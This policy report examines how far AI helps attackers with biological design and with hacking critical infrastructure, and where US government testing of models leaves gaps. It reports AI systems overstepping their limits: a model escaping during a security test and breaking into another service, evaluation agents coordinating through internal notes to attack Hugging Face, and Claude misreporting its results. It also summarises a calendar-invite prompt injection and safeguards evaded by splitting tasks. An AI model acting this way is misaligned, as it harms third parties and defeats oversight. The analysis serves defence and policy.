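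Testing is another obstacle. About 95% of the designs failed, and the team learned which ones worked by making them and trying them on bacteria, which is quick and safe. An attacker could not test hundreds of candidate human viruses without a high-containment laboratory and a great deal of skill. The attacker would also have to obtain DNA for every attempt, which would give suppliers that screen orders many chances to notice.

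General-purpose models are starting to do some of the same design work. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of RNA sequences with measured scores and asked it to predict the scores of others and design better ones. In about two hours, the model predicted more accurately than 90% of the 57 people who had tried the task, many of them candidates for specialist jobs in the field. Anthropic calls this kind of ability necessary but not sufficient for designing dangerous sequences. Still, the result means that governments cannot count on only specialists knowing how to use design tools.

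### The sceptics' case and the reply

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to work in, and its attempts to make biological weapons in the 1990s still failed. It killed people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a chemical weapon instead. A person with a good plan still has to carry out the physical steps, and no uplift study has tested producing a weapon in quantity or delivering it. The Congressional Research Service cautions that AI-generated designs may also fail.

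The laboratory trial fits this argument well. The models in the trial had outscored most virologists on written questions, but novices who used them did no better on the main measure than novices who didn't. If the novices had mainly lacked knowledge, AI should have helped them more.

People who worry about biological risk reply that this evidence is already old. The trial ended in August 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models it used several times. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They note that newer tools make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences, which were one of the main obstacles for their participants, and they expect novices to become better at using AI. The June 2026 open letter on DNA screening warned of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will "meaningfully erode" (quoted in The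 Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*).

AI's rapid progress is a good reason to repeat the trial but a weaker reason to assume that its result has changed. Scores on written tests rose between the trial and late 2026, but written tests had failed to predict the laboratory result. Better evidence would be progress on the tasks that stopped the novices, such as judging from a photograph whether cells are healthy. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, so even the 2025 models may have been able to help more than they did.

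Automation could weaken the sceptics' argument more than better advice does. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes AI systems that plan and carry out physical experiments by themselves. If a customer could send a plan to an automated laboratory and get back a result, the customer's own lack of laboratory skill would no longer matter. Like a DNA supplier, the laboratory's operator would then need to know who the customer was and what the order was for.

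People also disagree about which attackers to worry about. A novice whose very small chance of success is multiplied by 1.4 still has a very small chance, but one success might be enough to start an epidemic, so a modest uplift across millions of users could matter more than a large uplift for a few. Sceptics can answer that hardly any of those users want to hurt anyone, and that the few who do would mostly fail at steps where AI offers little help. Neither side has a good estimate of how many people would try, and uplift studies cannot provide one.

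### Results that would favour each policy

Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would provide the most useful new evidence. The organisers could recruit more people, give them more time and include some with a biology degree. The companies could help again. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading developers, was one of the original trial's funders but had no authority over its design.

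Suppose 30% of novices in the trial finished with AI and 7% without it. That result would strengthen the case for binding duties on AI developers, because voluntary testers who found that a model helped this much could not make the company hold it back. It would also support giving officials the power to stop a release, though less strongly if testers could not get past the model's safeguards, because the public would then not get the help that the trial's participants had.

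If AI helped trained biologists much more than novices, officials would have less reason to restrict public chatbots and more reason to check the identity of people who want the strongest biological features. Anthropic already does this for the less restricted version of its model, and a law could require other companies to do the same. If AI helped both groups only a little, that would favour keeping the voluntary system, in which CAISI continues testing and can warn of any change. It would also favour spending more of a limited budget on protecting hospitals and utilities, which hackers already attack.

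The case for controls on synthetic DNA depends less on how much AI helps. Five of the 76 people without AI finished the core tasks in eight weeks, so some novices can learn this kind of work from the internet, and a check on what they can order would be useful even if AI added nothing. The case for screening would be weaker if evidence showed that design tools could reliably produce working, dangerous sequences that no screening software recognises. Officials would then have to rely more on checking customers, and would have a stronger reason to regulate the design tools.

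## How much AI changes attacks on critical infrastructure

A hacker, unlike someone making a virus, can do almost everything on a computer, so tests of hacking are closer to the real activity than written tests of biology are. The evidence that AI helps hackers is therefore stronger. There is good evidence that AI finds software flaws faster than people do, growing evidence that it can carry out most of an intrusion by itself, and much less evidence that it lets attackers damage physical equipment.

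These tasks also get harder in that order. A model looking for flaws can work on its own copy of a program and fail thousands of times without consequences. An intruder has to find a way through someone else's network, and one mistake can alert the owner. To damage equipment, the intruder must also understand the particular plant. Starting a pump remotely may do no damage if a mechanical switch turns it off when the tank is full, or if an operator notices and closes a valve by hand.

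### Finding flaws and exploiting them

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, in April 2026, it reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to do something the system's owner has not allowed. Many flaws are hard to exploit because modern software has several layers of protection, and an attacker may have to combine flaws to get through them all. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about this step because Mythos Preview could turn separate flaws into a complete attack.

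In one test, Anthropic had its models try to exploit flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out some of the browser's other defences, so these exploits would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer. The gap was smaller on CyberGym, a set of tasks based on flaws in real software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6.

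The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Mythos Preview on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025.

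### Carrying out an intrusion

AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

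The ranges had no security staff or monitoring, so the results apply best to poorly defended networks, which many small utilities have. They apply less to a large bank, where staff might respond to an alarm within minutes.

AISI also estimates how long a task models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Over a year, tasks would become nearly three times as long at the first rate and nearly six times as long at the second. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster rate. AISI did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

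There is less public evidence about later models. AISI tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, but the tests became known mainly for the models' unauthorised actions. In September 2025, CAISI found that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. After the administration reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments, outsiders had to rely mostly on British results and the companies' own.

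Real attackers have also used AI this way. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. They told Claude it was working for a security company on legitimate tests, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each campaign.

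Some security specialists disputed the importance of that figure. Anthropic did not publish technical traces, such as the hackers' internet addresses, that other companies could have checked against their own records. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. Critics also pointed out that the attackers relied on familiar tools, and that hackers had automated routine work long before chatbots.

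The percentage also depends on how the work is measured. If a model sends thousands of requests and a person makes five decisions, the model does almost all the work by number of actions, but the attack still depends on the person who chose the target. Anthropic reported that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained logins that did not work, so people had to check its results. Anthropic also corrected its early statement that the attack involved thousands of requests per second. The corrected figure is thousands in total, often several per second.

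By late 2026, Anthropic was no longer the only source of evidence. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop* (2026) describes a system that Google's analysts found on an attacker's unprotected server. It studied new security patches for popular web applications, identified the flaws they fixed, then wrote and launched exploits without a person approving each attack. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites rather than infrastructure.

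The FBI warned in November that attackers had used ARTEX, an open-source AI agent that carries out much of a break-in by itself, against organisations in healthcare, energy, finance and other sectors. The security company Recorded Future counted 2,978 servers running ARTEX on 19 November, twice as many as a month earlier, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). Some of those servers may belong to security professionals testing their customers' systems, so the count does not measure attacks. Google's analysts say that such tools "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that defenders can find if they look.

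### Attacks that reached physical equipment

The best-documented AI-assisted attack on a utility targeted the water and drainage company serving Monterrey, Mexico. An unknown attacker broke into its office network in January 2026, during a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies. Dragos, an industrial security company, examined more than 350 files from the campaign, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos concludes in *AI in the Breach* that Claude did most of the technical work. OpenAI's models analysed the stolen data, and OpenAI later banned the accounts involved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack*.

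The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment. While exploring the office network, Claude found a server that linked the network to the systems that monitor and control the water equipment. Claude recognised the server's importance without prompting, read the maker's documentation and tried a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got into the control systems.

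AI helped the attacker in Monterrey work faster and understand what the server was for, but did not provide a new way to get into the server. Dragos estimates that AI cut the time needed to write attack tools from days or weeks to hours, but says current models do not provide new abilities specific to industrial systems. A hard-to-guess password stopped the attack, even though AI had done most of the work.

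Attackers did reach industrial equipment elsewhere in 2026, but the evidence that AI helped them is weaker.

| Target | What the attackers reached | Evidence that they used AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large food plant, Israel, May | Freezer controls and office computers | An investigator's inference | Compressors destroyed; production stopped for more than a week |
| More than 30 water systems, Minnesota, July | Computers that monitor and control equipment | None reported | Most utilities carried on by hand, and water quality did not suffer |
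| Siemens industrial controllers, United States, August | Data in controllers exposed to the internet | Government agencies identified AI-generated scripts | Preparation for later disruption, in the agencies' judgement |
| About 700 food businesses, France, October | Refrigeration controls | Not established | Spoiled food and at least 15 fires |

The Israeli case is the strongest candidate for an attack in which AI helped cause physical damage. KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026) quotes Omri Segev Moyal, whose company investigated the attack. He says the hackers went "almost like magic" from experimenting with the freezer controls to understanding them, and tried far more settings than a person could have in the time. This suggests they used AI, but an ordinary script can also try many settings quickly, so the speed is better evidence of automation than of AI.

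American officials were more definite about the Siemens controllers. The NSA, CISA, the FBI and two other agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI to write scripts that looked like legitimate monitoring software. The attackers searched for internet-reachable controllers with known flaws or weak logins. The agencies judged that the attackers were studying their targets and refining their tools so they could cause disruption later.

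France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, for the October attacks on supermarket refrigeration. According to MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026), the hackers also reached several small hydroelectric plants, with "moderate effects". The refrigeration attack may not have needed AI. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* reports that experts thought it looked easy, and that some of the equipment was obsolete or ran outdated software.

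Iranian hackers seem to be building AI into their work. In October 2024, OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to the group CyberAv3ngers, which had used ChatGPT to research industrial equipment. Two years later, Recorded Future found that servers the group probably used had software for accessing several AI models through one interface. It also saw the group's network communicating with servers that host Claude, but did not confirm any specific misuse. Sabin (2026) adds in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* that Recorded Future has not established whether AI was used in the refrigeration attacks.

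Laboratory tests show that AI could reduce the work of preparing such attacks. Claroty had AI recreate six months of research on a type of refrigeration controller that the hackers attacked. Sabin reports that this took 28 minutes and cost about $6, though Claroty already knew there was something to find. The security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an exploit for one industrial controller to another model. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* that the process left the device unusable. That would be a failure for a spy who wanted lasting access but might be acceptable to a saboteur.

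The security company Frenos found that three leading commercial AI models produced workable plans for attacking water and power systems in about 90% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model did so in 36% of attempts and the best American open-weight model in 5%, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Frenos supplied the information the models worked from, and the models sometimes skipped essential steps or assumed access they did not have.

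### Attacks on AI that operators have installed

In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, 37% of organisations had deployed or were testing AI to automate or improve industrial processes. Of the AI systems already in operation, 26% could send data or commands back to control systems, and for another 26% the organisation did not know whether they could. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) explains that these systems often combine products from several companies, none of which documents what the combined system can do.

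There appears to be no public record of an attacker taking over an operator's AI and using it to move equipment. But in August 2025, researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach demonstrated the method in a home. They hid instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming events, it read the instructions and later followed them, switching off lights, opening shutters and turning on a boiler. Google added protections after the researchers reported the problem.

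A plant's AI could have the same weakness if it reads outside text, such as supplier emails or maintenance reports, and can also change settings. In the SANS report, Michael Hoffman recommends checks between the AI and the equipment. They would reject any value beyond the equipment's limits, restrict how quickly settings can change, and require a person to approve changes that affect safety. These checks protect the plant whether the AI has made a mistake or an attacker is directing it.

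### Exploits and patches

Defenders can use AI too, so its effect partly depends on which side gains more time. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimated that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and 2019, but only five days in 2023. Defenders have not sped up nearly as much. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organizations took a median of 32 days to fully fix flaws in internet-facing devices such as firewalls, and left almost half of those flaws at least partly unfixed.

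The danger period for a flaw is roughly the gap between the two:

days exposed = day the owner installs the patch − day attackers have a working exploit

Suppose a software company publishes a patch on day 0. The table compares attackers who need five days to build an exploit with attackers who use AI and need one day. The 180 days for the plant to install the patch is an assumption, based on an operator that waits for a planned shutdown.

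| Owner | Patch installed | Days exposed, exploit on day 5 | Days exposed, exploit on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency that meets a three-day deadline | Day 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Typical owner of an internet-facing device | Day 32 | 27 | 31 |
| Plant that waits for a shutdown | Day 180 | 175 | 179 |

Faster exploits hurt careful owners most, because quick patching no longer protects them. The plant was already exposed for almost six months, so four more days make little difference. An increase in the number of flaws that somebody knows how to exploit, or in the number of people who can exploit them, is a bigger danger to the plant. If both double, the plant could face many more attacks even though each flaw stays open for about the same time.

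That increase seems to have begun. Google's analysts found that both disclosed flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. In August they also counted 22 zero-day exploits, which attackers use before a patch exists, up from an average of 8 a month in 2025. That month may have been unusual, and some of the rise in disclosures comes from defenders using AI to find flaws, as in Project Glasswing. AI also wastes the time of both attackers and defenders. After developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, hundreds of non-working exploits appeared online, and specialists had to check each one.

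AI can help write patches, but it can do little to shorten the wait for a plant shutdown to install them. So it probably helps defenders most when they write the software themselves and can update it centrally, as browser makers can. For now, it favours attackers where owners depend on a supplier's patch and cannot install it quickly, as in much of the water and power industry.

Detection could narrow the gap, since AI agents often generate a lot of detectable activity. But only 18% of the organisations in the SANS survey were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack on industrial systems.

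### Exposed equipment and default passwords

Sceptics think this attention to AI overlooks how most attacks on infrastructure succeed. Hammer argues in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* that every confirmed cyber incident at an American water plant, pipeline or power facility began with an ordinary weakness, such as a shared password or a remote login left on. In January 2024 attackers guessed a password in Muleshoe, Texas, and made a water tank overflow for 30 to 45 minutes. No cyberattack has blacked out the American grid or sent contaminated water to a tap. The Environmental Protection Agency reported in 2024 that more than 70% of the water systems it had recently inspected were violating basic security requirements.

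Skilled attackers use the same weaknesses. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found that CyberAv3ngers had spent 18 months building tools to change how industrial controllers work and to falsify what operators see on their screens. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) notes that the group did not need an unknown flaw, because the controllers were reachable from the internet. Sean Tufts of Claroty thinks geopolitics has increased industrial hacking more than AI has. Iran was at war with the United States in 2026, and Tufts says its hackers have "taken the gloves off".

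People who worry more about AI reply that many weak systems were safe only because few attackers could find them or knew what to do with them. In the SANS survey, 44% of organisations named devices reachable from the internet as a way into industrial networks, compared with 33% in 2025, and 39% had seen automated scanning and exploitation of such devices. It is hard to tell how much of this involved AI. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks says the same of the extra probing his company has seen.

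Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that an AI model that can recognise an industrial gateway and explain why it matters gives attackers knowledge they used to lack. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), the industrial security team of the Russian company Kaspersky, expects AI to soon close the skill gap between ordinary criminals and the specialists behind past attacks on physical systems.

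The Monterrey attack supports parts of both arguments. Claude gave an attacker with no evident industrial knowledge a target and a plan, but an ordinary password stopped the attacker. Governments and investigators have attributed the most damaging attacks of 2026 to Iranian state hackers, who could probably learn about industrial equipment without a chatbot. No inexperienced attacker is confirmed to have used AI to cause serious physical damage. A confirmed case would be strong evidence that a lack of expertise no longer prevents such attacks, and would strengthen the case for imposing duties on AI developers and controlling who may use their models.

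The value of helping defenders depends less on how this dispute turns out than the value of restricting models does. An attacker can use a factory-set password with or without AI, and a controller that nobody can reach from the internet is harder to attack with any tool. Restricting a model would not have protected the French supermarkets if the hackers did not use one. It might still delay attackers who rely on commercial models for most of the technical work, as the one in Monterrey did.

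Defenders can act without waiting for better evidence about AI, as Britain did in the autumn of 2026. After the French attacks, a researcher found a serious flaw in the refrigeration controllers that many British shops use. Within weeks, retailers, government agencies, security companies and the manufacturer took thousands of controllers off the open internet, sometimes by visiting sites in person. Cybernews' *Covert operation saves tens of thousands of UK fridges from rogue hackers* reports that the work protected tens of thousands of fridges and freezers, though smaller operators may still be exposed.

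## Which models and tools government testing misses

In the United States, developers decide whether to let the government test a model before release. The case for voluntary testing therefore depends on whether they submit the models and tools an attacker might use. Even if every leading company took part, testing could miss a good deal, because a model can be good enough for an attacker without being the best available.

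The table shows which developers each scheme covers. It counts only agreements that somebody has announced.

| Developers | Testing agreement with CAISI | White House accord | Framework under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Yes | Signed | Closed models only |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not signed | Closed models only |
| Meta and Nvidia | None announced | Signed | Closed models only |
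| Amazon | None announced | Not signed | Closed models only |
| Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot | None | Not signed | No realistic prospect of taking part |
| Makers of biological design tools | None announced | Not signed | Unlikely, because the threshold measures hacking |

### American developers outside the agreements

The gap in government testing is fairly small among American companies for now. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as clearly in the lead, and all three have agreements with CAISI. Meta is the most obvious company missing from these agreements. In the summer of 2026, its Muse Spark 1.1 model got onto the internet during a security test and broke into another company's service, as Nolan recounts.

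The framework may also stop covering dangerous capabilities once they are no longer state of the art. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but officials have not clearly defined either term. Suppose that in 2027 a smaller company finishes a closed model that is as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was in April 2026. The framework might not cover it because it would not be state of the art, even though the same ability alarmed officials enough to produce the June order.

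Reviews shortly before launch also miss how companies use models internally. OpenAI's researchers traced a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to early May, when agents working on an evaluation of an unreleased model were struggling with their security tasks and began leaving one another notes in an internal software repository. The agents then shared partial exploits and divided up the work. Officials have asked companies for nearly launch-ready versions, so a federal review would probably start too late to catch something like this. California, however, requires large developers to send it summaries of the risks from internal use.

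### Open-weight and Chinese models

Open-weight models are a much bigger gap. Anyone who downloads one can run it on a private computer, where the model's developer cannot see the requests or cut the user off. The framework leaves these models out and states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

Open models are only months behind closed ones. Through most of 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking. In July 2026 it tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2026 that open models trailed by six to seven months in hacking (*Open-weight models*). The two organisations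 used different tests, so the October figure does not mean that the gap has widened since July. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months.

This lag means that testing can help people prepare even for models that testers never see before release. If open models followed six or seven months behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, one of similar skill would have arrived in October or early November. Officials who knew Mythos Preview's abilities in April could have told hospitals and utilities roughly how long they had to prepare. But Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, so open models may take longer to match it.

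By late October an open model, GLM 5.3, could do some of this work. Epoch AI gave it security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into exploits that needed only one click from the victim, for about $1,000 each. Finding an unknown flaw is harder because there is no published fix to show where it is.

Chinese developers have also done less to make their models refuse dangerous requests. The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the evaluation's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In CAISI's September 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used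 a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Better safeguards would help less than these figures suggest, since a skilled user can often remove them from a downloaded model.

CAISI doesn't need a developer's agreement to test a model that anyone can download, so it can learn what Chinese open models can do. But by the time it tests them, copies are already in circulation. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the voluntary framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models (quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)).

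In 2025, officials also discussed letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and the NSA considered an official warning against using their models. These measures could keep an unsafe model off an American hospital's computers, but they would do little about a ransomware gang that had already downloaded one.

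The government has more influence over American companies that publish their models' weights. Testing before release arguably matters most for these companies, because they cannot undo a mistaken release. Yet Nolan found that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model for testing. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told industry at the August briefing they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

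Open models have benefits that restrictions could reduce. A firm that protects water plants can run one on its own machines without sending details of a customer's control network to an AI company. Open models also add competition, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration fears "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition. A voluntary test before release would preserve most of these benefits, since developers could still publish their models.

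### Biological design tools

CAISI's announced agreements are with companies known mainly for general-purpose models. Universities, non-profit institutes and small companies make many biological design tools, and none of these developers appears to have an agreement. Google DeepMind makes both general-purpose models and biological design tools, but public accounts of its agreement are about frontier models.

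The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards. It also cites a study in which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools and rated 13 as having high potential for misuse. Of those 13, 8 were fully open.

The 3% figure makes the problem look larger than it is, because many of the 375 tools probably need no safeguards. The number of tools to examine is better estimated at 13. A small agency could examine that many, and it would not need an agreement for any that are fully open.

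Design tools would still be hard to test. Testers can ask a chatbot questions and grade its answers, but a design tool produces a sequence, and the surest way to learn whether the sequence works is to make it, which nobody should do with a dangerous virus. Testers could use harmless stand-ins, as the Arc Institute did with viruses that infect bacteria, but they would then have to judge how well the results applied to human viruses.

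A test of an open tool may also become outdated when someone modifies the tool. The Arc Institute kept human viruses out of its training data, but another team reported in 2025 that further training could restore part of the missing ability.

No federal rule has directly covered design tools since Trump rescinded Biden's order. CAISI could narrow the gap by testing chatbots connected to design tools, since some users will use them together.

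### Biology in the federal tests

Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that the June order's benchmark measures only hacking. A model that could coach a novice through growing a virus but was mediocre at hacking would therefore not cross the threshold. The best general models tend to be good at both, so officials would probably get to review such a model anyway, but section 3 does not require them to ask it about pathogens.

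CAISI tests for biological danger under its own agreements but has published little detail. The fullest public results are from 2024, when its predecessor and the British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that both institutes had assessed Claude Opus 4 for catastrophic risks, including biological ones, but neither institute published a comparable account.

More recent public work has mostly concerned security. NIST says CAISI helped OpenAI and Anthropic find security problems in their systems, which both companies then fixed. Some of this work involved biology, because Anthropic let the two institutes attack the classifiers that block requests about biological weapons. These tests measure how hard the classifiers are to bypass, but not how much the model would help someone who bypassed them. CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek compared hacking, software and science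 skills but did not estimate how much the models would help a biological attacker.

Outsiders can therefore confirm that CAISI has tested models for biological danger, but they can't tell how it tests them, how often it does so now, or whether a result has ever delayed a release.

### What the government keeps secret

The June order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework that companies follow (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News, or by 13 October, according to Conner (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026), and there is no sign of a release since. Only participating companies get the details, so American allies do not know whether they could be trusted partners (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

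The Commerce Department had already removed the web page that announced the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) describes an error message at the old address, which later redirected visitors to CAISI's website. The removal hid little because the news had been public for a week.

The public has lost more from the halt to CAISI's reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials wanted a pause while the government carried out the June order, amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It adds that internal testing was to continue. The framework has been ready since August, but CAISI had still not resumed publishing in November, according to AP's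 *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

Members of Congress from both parties have objected. In *CAISI Letter*, Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" and said its DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe software. Democratic Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked in August why CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

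Some secrecy is reasonable. If developers knew the test questions, they could train a model on the answers, and its score would mean little. A hacking test may include unpatched software flaws, and a full set of correct answers about pathogens could help an attacker. Publishing an exact threshold would let a developer adjust a model to score just below it.

These reasons do not apply to the procedure, so the government could safely publish the criteria and time limits that De Mooy wants. It could also report how many models it has reviewed and how many developers made changes as a result. After a model's release, the government could publish overall scores without the questions, as CAISI did for DeepSeek. AP draws a comparison with car crash tests, whose results regulators already publish, though a crash test is less likely to teach someone how to cause harm.

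Secret work can also have outside checks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the government's evaluations, because these centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, and officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. An extra assessor would take up part of a 30-day review, but could catch a mistake that nobody outside government would otherwise see.

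### CAISI's money, leadership and legal standing

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP. CAISI does not appear to publish a staff count, but AP calls the center "tiny" and reports staff departures.

CAISI has a lot of models to test. Anthropic alone introduced at least seven in 2026. If the other four companies with agreements released models at the same pace, CAISI would have 35 a year to test and less than $290,000 to spend on each, even if it did nothing else. Many AI companies pay a single senior researcher more than that. The companies' own engineers help with the tests, and a minor update may need only a quick check. But Chinese models and design tools would add to the total, and CAISI would have to find most of the expertise to test those itself.

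Testing is also becoming harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told AP that older tests looked only at the final result. Testers now have to examine every step an agent takes, because it might book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way. Kapoor says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents behave in the real world.

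CAISI has had no permanent director since Chris Fall resigned after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, is running the center for now. The White House had removed Fall's predecessor, Collin Burns, over past work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. AI companies employ many of the people best qualified to test AI models, so a rule against hiring from them would leave few candidates.

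Because no statute establishes CAISI, the administration can change its name or its job without asking Congress. The administration has already renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials told AP that the administration had recently asked the center to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this arrangement will let politics influence the center's findings, while others think it could bring the center more attention and money.

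Members of Congress have tried to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the FRONTIER Act, wants to make it a permanent part of NIST. In April a group of House members asked for more funding in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million, ten times the current budget, but it stalled, and a procedural rule blocked an attempt in June to add money through another bill (Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). Even if the Act had passed, Congress would still have had to provide the money.

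### How much of the risk five companies cover

Supporters of voluntary testing can reply that the five companies with CAISI agreements include all the leaders, so when a new ability first appears, almost everyone who can use it does so through one of these companies. Two attacks partly support this. The hacker who broke into Monterrey's water company used Claude and OpenAI's models, and the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 relied on Claude.

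However, those cases are probably not typical of all attacks. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because it monitors its own service. Nobody monitors a private copy of an open model, so attackers who use one are less likely to appear in the record.

The agreements probably cover most of the hacking risk from the newest abilities for about half a year, until open models catch up. This assumes that CAISI has time to test the models and that companies act on what it finds. Chatbots that give advice on biology may follow a similar pattern, since SaferAI also found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind in that field. The agreements cover almost none of the risk from specialised design tools.

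Compulsory testing would cover only some of the models and tools that government testing now misses. If Congress wrote the law broadly enough, it could require Meta, Amazon, American open-weight developers and the makers of design tools to submit to testing. But only the Chinese government could make a Chinese company submit a model before publishing it.

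## Whether governments learn of attacks and failures in time

After a model's release, officials depend mostly on reports from others to learn what testing missed. A developer can see what its customers ask and what its own agents do, because the model runs on its servers. A hospital or water company can see that its computers have failed. If an attacker runs a private copy of an open-weight model, the victim may be the only one with anything to report.

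Developers and victims both have reasons not to report attacks and failures. A developer that admits its model broke into another company could lose customers, face lawsuits and prompt new restrictions. The fear of restrictions became more realistic in June, when Fable 5 was shut down a day after the White House heard about a weakness in its safeguards. An infrastructure operator that admits a breach may face regulators, customers whose data leaked and higher insurance premiums. Some organisations also report nothing because they have not noticed anything wrong.

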